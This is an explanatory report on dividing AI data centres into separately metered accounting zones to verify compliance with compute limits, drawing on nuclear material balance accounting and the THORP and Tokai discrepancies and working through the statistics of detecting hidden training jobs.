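# Dividing AI Compute Clusters into Separately Accountable Zones

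## What it means to divide a cluster into accountable zones

An accountable zone is a part of an AI data centre with its own boundary, meters and accounts. Dividing a data centre into zones is meant to help check that a company or state keeps to agreed limits on the AI systems it builds and runs. Suppose an outside inspector (the verifier) knows that a site holds 32,000 AI chips. The company or state that runs the site (the operator) hands over what it says is a full list of the work the chips did in the last three months. Every item on the list may be true, but the operator could still have left something out. Drawing up accounts for one part of the site at a time is meant to let the verifier see where the missing chip time went. Nuclear inspectors similarly split a plant into "material balance areas" and measure what each one holds and what passes in and out.

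Current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by passing vast amounts of data through the network and repeatedly correcting it. Inference means using the trained model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. Both run on accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so operators join many of them into a cluster through a network called the interconnect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even when its parts are in different locations, though most operators keep the parts together to reduce communication overhead.

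Training uses the interconnect far more heavily than inference does. The machines in a training run exchange corrections and intermediate results throughout, while a machine that answers questions sends out little more than text. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the company Lucid Computing, describes a design that uses this difference to tell training from inference by restricting traffic.

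### Why proposals count compute

Sastry and colleagues argue for compute, the calculation that the chips do, as a point of control on four grounds. Large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in power-hungry buildings, which are hard to overlook. A government can keep a chip out of someone's hands, which is much harder with data or an algorithm. Computing power is a quantity, and a small number of firms dominate the supply chain. (The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts the share of the most advanced AI chips that one company, TSMC, manufactures at about 90%.)

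High-end AI chips seem better suited to verification than the other inputs to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares these inputs by how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space. Electricity needs large installations, but it has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would draw inspectors into matters unrelated to AI. High-end chips are both specialised and bulky, so a verifier can count them with less intrusion.

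Sastry and colleagues write that computational power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That is fair for the number of chips in a building and their rated speed, but much less obvious for the work the chips did last month. The case for zones depends on measuring that work.

### The four parts of a zone

A zone's boundary has to be set first, because its accounts are meaningless if work can cross the boundary undetected. Each zone needs one boundary for data and another for electricity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) draws the data boundary around a whole data centre, with a recording device on every wire that carries information in or out, and assumes physical monitoring of the building so that no traffic can bypass the devices. For electricity, Baker and colleagues mention inspections for hidden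 power cables and unmetered backup generators. The two boundaries may not enclose the same machines. If one power feed serves two racks that the network treats as separate groups, someone has to rewire the power or the network before a single set of accounts can cover both.

The second part is a list of the chips inside. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors could check such a list. The operator sends serial numbers and a map of the racks in advance, and the inspectors then look at a random sample of devices on site. They should also test whether the equipment works. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers they had already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald focus on whether chips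 are in the right country. A zone's list would also have to record moves within the site, since a server moved between zones mid-month could otherwise appear in both accounts or in neither.

Meters, the third part, can record electricity, network traffic or how long chips were active. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that power meters and bandwidth monitors that operators add to existing hardware cannot show what is being computed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) finds that a power meter also cannot determine the exact amount of hidden compute, only a range of possible values.

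So the verifier needs a fourth part, a ledger, to set against the readings. For each zone and period it works out one remainder:

unaccounted compute = available chip-hours − verified declared use − verified idle time − verified downtime

A chip-hour is one accelerator available or in use for one hour. A zone of 72 accelerators has 51,840 chip-hours available over a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms 47,000 chip-hours of declared use, 3,000 of idle time and 1,200 of downtime, then 640, or about 1.2%, are unaccounted for. The gap could come from sloppy logging or from an unreported job that ran on all 72 chips for almost nine hours. The verifier has to check every deduction, including idle time, because an operator could hide an unreported job by recording it as idle time or downtime.

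The ledger helps a data centre show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for anyone to have carried out a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this argument and calls it non-trivial for most methods of classifying what chips do. Whether the argument holds depends on the size of the violation. A remainder of 640 chip-hours is far too small for a large training run but could be enough for a small job.

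### Where a boundary could run

Data centres already have a physical hierarchy, and a zone boundary could follow any level of it. Some measurement points are already there in ordinary operation, but others would need new equipment.

| Level | What it contains | What a verifier could read there |
|---|---|---|
| Server | A machine with several accelerators | Electricity, from a meter on the power distribution unit that feeds it; serial numbers of the devices |
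| Rack | A cabinet of servers | The operator's rack-level inventory; traffic on the links that leave the rack |
| Network pod | Machines behind a shared network connection, from one rack to thousands of chips | Traffic in and out, given a tap or a limiter on that connection |
| Hall or building | A room of racks, or all the rooms under one roof | No specific meter in the scheme of Baker and colleagues |
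| Site | Everything behind the outer fence | Total electricity, from a few standard meters; all traffic with the outside world |

A "pod" has no fixed size. In Lucid Computing's example, it is a single rack of 72 GPUs, while Cankaya and colleagues use the term for a unit of thousands of TPUs.

Metering smaller units gives more precise readings but costs more. Baker and colleagues explain that a meter on the whole site also measures the cooling plant, ordinary processors and network switches. The verifier must estimate their consumption and subtract it to find what the accelerators used, and each estimate adds error. A meter on each accelerator avoids most of that error, but it may require altering the server's design to fit a device between every chip and its power supply, across thousands of chips. A less invasive method may be possible, since Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads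 from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's current with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that loops round a cable without cutting into it.

Recording traffic also costs more the further in the boundary is drawn. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's value, and that optical taps on its internal traffic would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. These are estimates from a research note, not supplier quotes, but a difference of at least twentyfold is large enough to affect where someone draws the boundary. The verification proposals concentrate on chips, servers, pods and whole sites, and oddly omit halls and buildings, whose walls and doors make them natural places for a boundary.

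### Chips, chip-hours and operations

People who discuss "how much compute" a site has may mean any of three quantities. Chips are a stock: an inspector who miscounts them on Monday can count again on Tuesday. Chip-hours are capacity over time. Each accelerator supplies 24 of them a day whether or not anyone has work for it, and an hour that passes unused is gone, so nobody can go back and recount it. Baker and colleagues point out that the industry already bills in chip-hours, which makes them a familiar unit with many physical traces. Operations are the individual arithmetic steps, and they follow from the other quantities only with an extra assumption:

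operations = number of chips × active seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a piece of work achieves. Chips fall short of the peak for ordinary reasons, such as waiting for data from memory or another chip. Baker and colleagues say that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming, and that training commonly reaches about 50%. Heavy demand does not ensure high utilisation, and *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) cites six months of records from 155,410 GPUs at the Chinese company Alibaba as evidence of this.

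Lucid Computing's brief has a worked case that ties the units together. It imagines a frontier training run of about 10^27 operations on chips that can each do 10^16 operations a second, at 40% utilisation. This comes to 69 million chip-hours, or roughly 32,000 chips for three months. (The company had an AI model produce the analysis; the arithmetic holds.)

Suppose instead that the operator has found a way to reach 50% and doesn't disclose it. The declared run then needs only about 56 million chip-hours, but a verifier who still assumes 40% will attribute 69 million to it. That leaves the operator nearly 14 million chip-hours for other work, enough for a hidden run a quarter the size of the declared one, even if every meter is accurate and every chip is on the list.

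Baker and colleagues would have the verifier guard against this by assuming high utilisation, which reduces the credit for each declared job. But then an honest operator who runs at 40% cannot account for 14 million chip-hours. They suggest estimating what good engineers can reach in practice, and perhaps helping weaker operators reach it, with compensation. Some uncertainty would remain under these remedies, and the rules determine which side bears it.

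Operations can also be counted in two ways. Training alternates between a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights using intermediate results from the forward pass. Fetching those results from memory can be slower than computing them again, so engineers often have the chips repeat the work. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish model operations, which count each necessary step once, from hardware operations, which include the repeats.

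Suppose an operator honestly declares a run at 10^25 operations, counting only those the model requires, while the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25 because they recomputed some results. A verifier who estimates hardware operations from power readings could not distinguish the gap of 5 × 10^24 from an unreported run half the size of the declared one. In terms of utilisation, the hardware may run at 60% of its peak while the operations the model requires account for only 40% of peak. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio between the two counts that an operator may claim. A cap of exactly one would close the gap by forbidding recomputation, but it would make training substantially less efficient. In inference, the two counts agree by default. Any ledger or legal threshold measured in operations has to specify which count it uses.

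### Known sites and hidden ones

Zones help a verifier account for the use of AI data centres it already knows about. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task from establishing that nobody has hidden AI data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Even a perfect set of zone accounts at every declared site would reveal nothing about a warehouse of smuggled accelerators in another province. Cankaya and colleagues put undeclared computing resources outside the scope of their work for the same reason.

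Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through their supply chain over searching for secret data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that large clusters would be known and monitored under an agreement, and that violations would be more likely in small secret data centres. How serious this is depends on what the rule restricts, since a few hidden racks are far more useful for an experiment than for a frontier training run.

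An undeclared cluster inside a declared data centre doesn't fit neatly into either of the two tasks. Baker and colleagues class it with hidden clusters. Zones could help detect it, but only if together they cover the entire site, including supposedly empty rooms and power feeds that supposedly serve something else. A plan that meters the declared racks and leaves the rest of the building unassigned would miss the undeclared cluster.

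The two tasks also interact. Baker and colleagues reason that a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected, so once accounting at known sites is good enough, cheating will move elsewhere. A cheat could also split the violation between the routes. As a buffer, they suggest setting a lower threshold for each task, for instance at half the amount that would count as a violation overall.

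### Designs that supply some of the parts

No published proposal appears to combine the boundary, the chip list, the meters and the ledger into a complete zone scheme for compute, though the parts exist in separate designs. Lucid Computing comes closest on the boundary. Its brief proposes regrouping a data centre's machines into pods, limiting the traffic on each pod's outside connection and physically securing the equipment. However, the design aims to make large training runs uneconomic rather than to account for each pod's chip-hours, and the company says it has not yet been implemented or tested by adversaries. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* also considers interconnect limits between individual accelerators or pods. Baker and colleagues provide the accounting and the choice of meters but do not partition the site, and Avellar and Grunewald provide a way to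 check the chip list.

Combining these proposals would take further work because they apply at different levels. Lucid Computing draws its boundary around a rack in its main example, Cankaya and colleagues draw theirs around a data centre, and Baker and colleagues suggest an electricity meter at a server. Cankaya and colleagues say that taps could go at any level of the network between the site's edge and its machines, so their boundary could move inward to match. The ledger would then need rules for jobs that run across several zones at once, as large training runs normally do.

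## What accounting areas at nuclear plants have detected and missed

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have kept separate accounts for each area that nuclear material passes through for half a century. They check that states do not divert material from power stations and fuel plants to weapons. Their agreements with states follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, which makes accounting the main safeguard and treats seals and cameras as complementary. For each area, the inspectors must state how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is.

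### Drawing the areas

For each material balance area, someone must be able to determine how much nuclear material is in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, determine the stock inside by a set procedure. If transfers can't be measured, material can cross the boundary without being recorded, and if the stock can't be checked, the records can come to differ from what is actually there. An area can be a whole plant, part of a plant or, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains, a group of small locations across a country.

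Operators and inspectors take readings at key measurement points, where the material is in a form they can measure. These include the inputs, outputs and stores of each area. The form matters for spent reactor fuel because operators can dissolve the fuel, weigh the tank that holds it and analyse a sample, but they cannot directly weigh the plutonium inside an intact fuel rod.

The IAEA's model agreement sets four criteria for drawing the areas:

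- The size of an area should be related to how accurately inspectors can establish its balance.
- Inspectors should use containment (walls, vessels, seals) and surveillance to help ensure that they have measured every flow, so that they can concentrate on a few key points.
- They may merge several areas, even at distinct sites, if this is consistent with their verification needs.
- A state may request a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information.

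The special area works because calculating a balance requires only quantities, so inspectors can measure what enters and leaves a secret process step without learning how the step works. The operator still can't close the area off completely, because the second condition requires that someone be able to establish the stock inside. An AI company would probably want similar treatment for its training methods.

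### The balance and its error

At the end of each period, the operator measures the stock in the area and works out one figure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. Its books should then show 50 kg. If a measurement finds 47 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. A negative difference would mean the area had apparently gained material.

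Whether 3 kg of unaccounted-for material is a concern depends on how the plant handles its material. Some areas hold only separate items, such as complete fuel assemblies, that an inspector can count and identify. The IAEA says that the unaccounted-for amount in these areas should be zero, and that any other figure indicates a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake. In areas that handle material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, a non-zero figure is normal because every measurement has some error and material sticks to equipment.

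The glossary gives the standard deviation of the error expected when closing a balance as 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing (dissolving spent fuel to recover its uranium and plutonium) and 25% for a separate waste store. If the example is a reprocessing area and the 1% applies to the 300 kg it received, the standard deviation is 3 kg. Measurement error alone would then produce a gap of at least 3 kg, in either direction, about a third of the time.

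A standard deviation of 1% becomes alarming at a large plant. At Tokai in Japan, 1,003 tonnes of spent fuel yielded 6.9 tonnes of plutonium, or just under 7 kg per tonne, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). A plant that processed 700 tonnes of similar fuel a year would handle about 4.8 tonnes of plutonium, so one standard deviation would be about 48 kg a year. That is enough for about six bombs, based on the newspaper Dawn's description of 206 kg of plutonium as enough for 25.

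An inspector who wants few false alarms has to set the threshold higher still. At two standard deviations, or 96 kg, only about 2% of balances would trigger an alarm when nothing was missing, but a theft of exactly 96 kg would go undetected half the time. More frequent balances help somewhat. If the plant draws up a balance every six months, the standard deviation for each period falls to 24 kg, which is still three bombs' worth. For high-throughput plants, the glossary also describes "near real time accountancy", in which the operator keeps a running account and estimates the contents of equipment when they can't be measured.

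Dividing such a plant into more areas reduces the error much less than one might hope. If the areas are in series, all 4.8 tonnes pass through each one, so a 1% error is 48 kg in every area. The extra boundaries do narrow down where a loss occurred, provided the loss is large enough to distinguish from the error.

### Seals, cameras and the shipper's figures

Seals and cameras save inspectors from having to measure everything again. When a reactor runs for more than a year between refuellings, nobody can open the core for the annual check. The IAEA relies on the seal it placed on the core after the previous inspection and verifies the fuel at the next opening. The seal shows whether anyone has had access since the last count, so its value depends on that count being correct. If containment changes unexpectedly and someone could have removed material, the model agreement requires the state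 to report the change without delay.

Another check compares two parties' figures for the same batch. If the sender declares 100 kg in a drum and the recipient measures 95 kg, there is a "shipper/receiver difference" of 5 kg. The IAEA's model agreement puts this difference on its own line and adjusts the books for it before anyone calculates the figure for material unaccounted for. As a result, a loss before the recipient's first measurement may not show up in that figure.

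At reprocessing plants, the shipper's figure is the reactor operator's estimate of how much plutonium the fuel should contain, calculated from the fuel's history in the reactor. The reprocessing plant measures the plutonium after dissolving the fuel. In the two best-documented cases, at THORP and Tokai, comparing the two figures revealed the discrepancy.

### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, treated each main part of the plant as a material balance area. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) describes the arrangement from the operator's side. Fuel moved from a storage area to the "Head End", where machines cut it into short lengths and dissolved it in nitric acid. The liquid then went through a centrifuge to one of two accountancy tanks, where operators weighed and sampled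 it. Until this measurement, the plant's accounts relied on figures from the reactor records.

A feed pipe to one of the accountancy tanks broke from metal fatigue. The accounting had contributed to the damage. The tanks hung from weighing devices and could sway, and from 1996 the operators stirred them for longer, and while they were only partly full, to see if this would make the measurements more accurate. The escaped liquid collected on the floor of a closed, steel-lined cell that nobody normally entered.

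The warnings came over several months. The dates and responses below come mainly from *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), a US Department of Energy bulletin that summarises the official board of inquiry's findings. The percentages come from Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2004 | Shipper/receiver difference of 0.59%, against a normal margin of ±0.45% | Accounting staff were not concerned |
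| November 2004 and February 2005 | Uranium in samples from the cell's sump, the low point where leaks collect | No evidence that anyone acted |
| About 15 January 2005 | Sump level and cell temperature rose quickly as the pipe broke | The leak continued |
| March 2005 | Difference of 3%, which an independent check confirmed | Staff blamed the complexity of the calculation |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Differences of 3.9% and then 9% | Staff recalculated |
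| 18 April 2005 | Calculation showed a loss over three processing campaigns | The operator shut the plant |
| 20 April 2005 | A camera showed liquid on the cell floor | The operator notified the UK regulator |

About 83,000 litres of liquid had escaped. The DOE bulletin says it contained roughly 19 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and fission products, while Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* gives later figures of 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. At the same 8 kg per bomb, that is enough plutonium for about twenty bombs. The liquid stayed inside the building, and the operator recovered it.

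The accounts showed that material had gone missing somewhere between the fuel store and the accountancy tanks, which correctly pointed to the Head End. The operator could not identify the cell or the pipe from the accounts, and had to send in a camera.

The plant's other records could have located the leak more precisely. Its control system logged the volume of liquid that left the centrifuge tank and the volume that reached the accountancy tank, and a growing gap between the two would have traced the leak to a single stretch of pipe. Operators didn't routinely check these records, and Burrows and colleagues believe the gap would have been noticeable only once the leak was large. The sump also had a level gauge, but it gave more than 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and operators investigated two of them. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the gauge's reading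 jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres when engineers reset it.

According to the UK inspectorate's account in *Culture clubbed* (Nuclear Engineering International), the leak went undetected for about eight months. The first deviation was 0.59%, when 0.45% was normal, so treating it as noise was understandable. The delay after March is harder to excuse. A 3% difference was more than six times the normal margin, but staff kept the plant running for more than a month because they believed that a modern plant with welded pipes could not lose so much material. The IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, were continuously present at the plant with their own instruments. A zone scheme for compute would need a rule for who must act on an unexplained difference, and how soon.

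### The plutonium discrepancies at Tokai

Between 1977 and September 2002, the Tokai reprocessing plant measured a total of 206 kg less plutonium in its dissolved fuel than the power stations had calculated was in the fuel they sent. The Japanese government published this figure in January 2003 and reduced it to 59 kg that April in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report by the science ministry (MEXT) on improvements to the plant's accounting.

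The ministry traced the other 147 kg to three causes. About 12 kg had stuck to the cut-up metal cladding of the fuel rods, which the plant discarded before the first measurement. Another 29 kg had decayed while the fuel was in storage, a loss the accounts ignored until 1994. The remaining 106 kg was in solid residue that workers washed out of a filter and into the tanks for highly radioactive waste, by a route that bypassed the input accountability tank.

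Plutonium had bypassed the key measurement point for years, so the area did not fully meet the first condition for a material balance area. A more precise instrument on the accountability tank would not have helped, because that plutonium never entered the tank.

UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to sample the waste tanks at random. The results, which the IAEA passed on in 1998, differed from the operator's declarations. Japan took another five years to correct the accounts, and MEXT acknowledged that it should have been faster.

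The comparison located the discrepancy less precisely here than at THORP, showing only that it arose somewhere between the power stations' calculations and the accountability tank. The cause could have been an error in a reactor calculation, radioactive decay, or material in scrap cladding or an unmeasured pipe. The investigators had to build a neutron detector for the cladding and improve their analysis of the waste before they could say how much of the discrepancy came from each source.

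Nobody gave a specific explanation for the last 59 kg, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed. MEXT considered a discrepancy of this size reasonable given the errors in the measurements and calculations, and the IAEA confirmed the revised figures. But 59 kg is enough for about seven bombs, and accounting with an error that large cannot by itself rule out theft. MEXT also relied on seals, surveillance, inspections and checks of the plant's design to conclude that nobody had diverted any plutonium.

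WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign newsletter, reported a separate 70 kg plutonium discrepancy at a plant in Japan. Officials said they knew where the plutonium was and that IAEA inspectors had verified the residue. They also admitted having known of the problem since 1988, but they reported it in their records of the plant's total only after an outside group, the Nuclear Control Institute, raised the question.

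### Is nuclear accounting a poor model for AI?

The most basic objection to the analogy is that a chip-hour leaves no material behind. Plutonium stays where someone puts it, apart from slow and predictable decay. At THORP the missing liquid was still on the floor in April, and at Tokai chemists could sample waste that had been in the tanks for years.

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, but better algorithms can reduce the computation needed for a dangerous AI system, so an allowance for error that is safe this year may not be safe in three years.

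An institution like the IAEA may be hard to reproduce for AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) defends the comparison between nuclear and AI verification, but concedes that states are probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI because they have treated AI security as a fairly low priority. It also reports that the early IAEA system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections.

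Baker's reply rests on a review of three groups of treaties: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those that limited American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those that banned nuclear tests. He finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system of each group. The failures he describes occurred in the weaker systems that these grew out of. He argues that the main difficulties of verifying AI treaties (secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent) could be reduced to levels that states have managed before. But first, someone would have to develop secure, affordable ways to verify chips without exposing private data, and states would have to set up an initial system that they can strengthen later.

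On this view, the IAEA's methods can be used for AI before a similar agency for AI exists. Unique identifiers, seals, surveillance and checks of a building's layout can all work at sites without uranium. Baker roughly estimates that inspections of AI data centres would cost about the same as states already accept under nuclear treaties, or less.

This answers the political objection well, though with less evidence than "no known major failure" suggests. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations against the strongest systems, and a successful violation might never have become known. His answer to the physical objection is less complete. To check what chips have been used for, he relies on mechanisms built into the chips, which still needed research and development in 2023. He does not claim that a material balance would show how chips had been used.

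The objection and the reply are easier to reconcile once chips and their work have separate accounts:

| Nuclear practice | AI chips | Computing work |
|---|---|---|
| Recounting the stock | Carries over: inspectors can check serial numbers again, and the gap should be zero | Does not carry over: past work leaves no stock |
| Shipper/receiver comparison | Carries over: the list of chips sent should match the list received | Carries over in part, where two zones keep separate records of the traffic between them |
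| Seals and cameras | Carry over: they can show whether someone opened or moved a server | Carry over only as protection for meters and cables; they do not show what a chip computed |
| Key measurement points | Doors and loading bays | Power feeds and network links, whose readings measure the work only indirectly |
| Expected error | None, as with sealed items | A percentage that grows with the site, as with bulk material |

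Chips resemble fuel assemblies, so accounts for them can be as strict as those for a facility that stores nuclear material as separate items, provided that inspectors also check for dummy chips.

As with bulk nuclear material, a verifier has to estimate the flow of computing work from indirect readings. A nuclear plant can correct its books by taking a physical inventory, but computing work leaves no stock to measure. An unmetered network link between two zones would leave work out of the accounts, as the filter washings at Tokai did with nuclear material. Unlike the Tokai material, which was found in a tank years later, the missing work could not be found afterward.

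## How dividing a cluster changes what can be detected

Inspectors can recount chips, but they can't go back and measure past work, so each zone needs one ledger for its chips and another for its chip-hours. Dividing the site makes a hidden job much easier to find if the job stays inside one zone, but it helps far less, and sometimes not at all, if the operator spreads the job over every zone.

### The chip ledger and the chip-hour ledger

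The chip ledger works like the nuclear balance for sealed items:

opening count + arrivals − removals − closing count = 0

Suppose a zone starts the month with 5,000 accelerators, receives 40 and sends 60 away for repair. The inspector should find 4,980. If there are only 4,978, two are missing, and someone can check the serial numbers and look for them. A server that moves between two zones appears as a removal in one zone's ledger and an arrival in the other's, so the verifier can match the entries. These moves cancel out when the verifier adds up all the zones.

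The dates of the moves matter too, because the hours a zone must account for depend on how many chips it has and for how long. Forty accelerators that arrive halfway through a 30-day month add 14,400 available chip-hours. If the ledger records them as arriving on the first day, it overstates the zone's available chip-hours by another 14,400.

The chip-hour ledger has a different form:

available − declared − idle − down = unaccounted

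Unlike the nuclear balance, this equation has no opening stock, closing stock or transfers.

In a nuclear plant, measuring the closing stock lets accountants check the same material a second time. *Tritium Accountancy and Unmeasurable Inventories in Fusion Reactors* (Avenhaus and Spannagel, 1997) describes starting each new period from a weighted average of the stock predicted from the books and the stock just measured, with more weight on the more accurate figure. A measurement in April can therefore reveal an error made in March. The chip-hour ledger starts from zero each month, so no April measurement can correct March's figures. If a meter fails for a week, the verifier has to rely on whatever other records survive.

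Chip-hour accounting has a small statistical advantage over nuclear accounting, though. In nuclear accounting, each intermediate stock measurement ends one period's balance and starts the next, which links the errors of the two balances (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985, *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*). Successive chip-hour balances have no such link, so they share only persistent errors, such as those from a badly calibrated meter.

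The balance has no entry for transfers between zones because a chip-hour is always used where the chip is, so one zone cannot send spare hours to another. Zones exchange data instead: weights, corrections to weights, training examples, and questions and answers. A megabyte might take a second of computing to produce or a week, so nobody can convert traffic into chip-hours and enter it in the balance. Traffic records provide a separate check. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, for example, the operator must be able to show later that its declared work matches the recorded traffic.

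A job that spans several zones still has to be divided among their ledgers. If a job used two million chip-hours across two zones and the operator claimed the full amount in both, it could hide two million chip-hours of other work. The verifier therefore needs a site-wide list of jobs, with each job's shares adding up to its total. Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar check for cloud companies, which would add up a customer's jobs and compare the sum with the accelerator-hours billed. They warn that a customer could split its work among several providers, so the providers would need to share information.

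Baker and colleagues identify a subtler loophole at sites with different kinds of hardware. In their simplified example, one server can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B in a given time, and a second server can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims to have run each server on its slower job, completing 100 operations of each job. It actually ran each server on its faster job and completed 200 of each, half of them in secret. If the servers were in separate zones, both zones' ledgers would balance. The proposed remedy is to accept only claims that assign jobs to hardware reasonably efficiently, which the verifier can check only by looking at the zones together.

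Complete job records can also support a claim about only part of a site, which is in effect an account of a single zone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that an operator running scientific simulations could combine its job records into a statement that one set of chips did no AI work in a particular month.

### One hidden job in twenty zones

An invented site is enough to show the arithmetic. None of the figures below comes from measurements at a real data centre.

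The site has 100,000 accelerator chips and the accounting period is 30 days, so 72 million chip-hours are available. The operator divides the site into 20 equal zones of 5,000 chips, each with 3.6 million chip-hours. A meter estimates the chip-hours used, with a standard error (the standard deviation of its error) of 3% of the capacity it measures. All other entries in the ledger are correct.

The operator hides a job of one million chip-hours, or about 1,390 chips running all month. With a single meter for the site, the standard error is 2.16 million chip-hours, so the hidden job is only 0.46 standard errors. Measurement error alone would produce a gap at least that large in about a third of months with no hidden job.

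With a meter on each zone, the standard error in a zone is 108,000 chip-hours. If the whole job runs in one zone, it produces a gap of 9.3 standard errors there. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that size, and the verifier also knows which 5,000 chips to ask about.

If the operator instead spreads the job evenly, each zone contains 50,000 hidden chip-hours, or about 69 chips' worth. That is still 0.46 standard errors, because the error and the hidden job in each zone are both one-twentieth of their size for the whole site.

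### When the errors cancel and when they add up

The verifier can still add up the 20 zone readings. If their errors are independent, some meters read high and others low, so much of the error cancels. The standard error of the sum is √20 × 108,000, or about 483,000 chip-hours. The hidden million chip-hours are then 2.1 standard errors, which is suspicious but far from conclusive. If every meter has the same error, nothing cancels. The standard error of the sum is then 20 × 108,000, or 2.16 million chip-hours, and the hidden job is again only 0.46 standard errors.

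The improvement to 2.1 comes from having 20 independent measurements, not from the boundaries. Twenty independent meters in a row on the site's main power cable, each with a 3% error, would give the same result. A verifier worried only about evenly spread use might find that cheaper than rewiring the building.

Real errors are likely to be partly shared across meters. Suppose each meter's 3% error consists of a 1% error common to all the meters and an independent error of about 2.8% (errors combine as squares). The standard error of the sum rises from 483,000 to about 852,000 chip-hours, and the hidden job's million chip-hours fall from 2.1 standard errors to 1.2. Adding zones would shrink only the independent part, so even with an unlimited number of zones, the hidden job would not exceed 1.4 standard errors.

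Zones may share errors because their meters come from one factory or depend on one reference instrument, or because the verifier applies the same wrong assumption about utilisation to every zone. The operator can also cause shared errors. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* notes that random meter noise averages away the longer the verifier watches, whereas the energy each operation takes depends on settings the operator controls. An operator who runs all 20 zones can choose the same energy-efficient settings in all of them.

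Nuclear specialists have looked for ways to remove shared errors. *Evaluation of Test- and Estimation Procedures for the Detection of Material Losses* suggests supervising a plant closely for an initial period, so that inspectors can be sure nothing goes missing. Any apparent loss in that period must be measurement error, and inspectors can correct for the constant part of it later. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010), a study of monitoring reactors by the particles they give off, similarly finds that calibrating the detector on an earlier fuel cycle most effectively reduced the effect of its bias. At a data centre, the verifier could run known jobs in every zone for a few days and record how far each meter was off. This would work for a badly calibrated meter but much less well for settings that the operator can change after the supervised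 period.

Subtracting one zone's reading from another's also cancels any error the two share. A zone with a million hidden chip-hours would stand out from the other 19 even if every meter read 3% low. This comparison cannot detect hidden work spread evenly across the zones, because that work raises every reading by the same amount.

### The price of running many tests

A verifier needs an alarm threshold, the size of gap that triggers an investigation. With one meter and normally distributed errors, a threshold of 1.64 standard errors produces a false alarm in 5% of months when the operator has done nothing wrong. If the verifier applied that threshold to each of 20 zones with independent errors, at least one zone would raise a false alarm in 64% of such months, and investigators would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

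To keep the site's overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the rate for each of the 20 zones must fall to about 0.26%, because 0.9974 to the 20th power is roughly 0.95. This raises each zone's alarm threshold from 1.64 to 2.80 standard errors, or about 302,000 chip-hours. Avenhaus and Spannagel use the same multiplication rule for separate tests with independent errors.

The higher alarm threshold hardly affects detection of a job that produces a gap of 9.3 standard errors in one zone, but it makes a job spread over many zones much harder to detect. If the errors are independent and the verifier tests each zone separately, the chance of at least one alarm is 79% when the hidden million is split over four zones, less than 30% over ten, and 18% over all twenty. A single meter for the whole site would have a 12% chance of detecting the same job.

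Twenty gaps of 2.80 standard errors add up to 8.4% of the site's capacity, or about 6 million chip-hours. Chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation, would perform roughly 9 × 10^24 operations in that time, which is one month's total. At that rate, the total would reach 10^26 operations in a little under a year. That was the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force.

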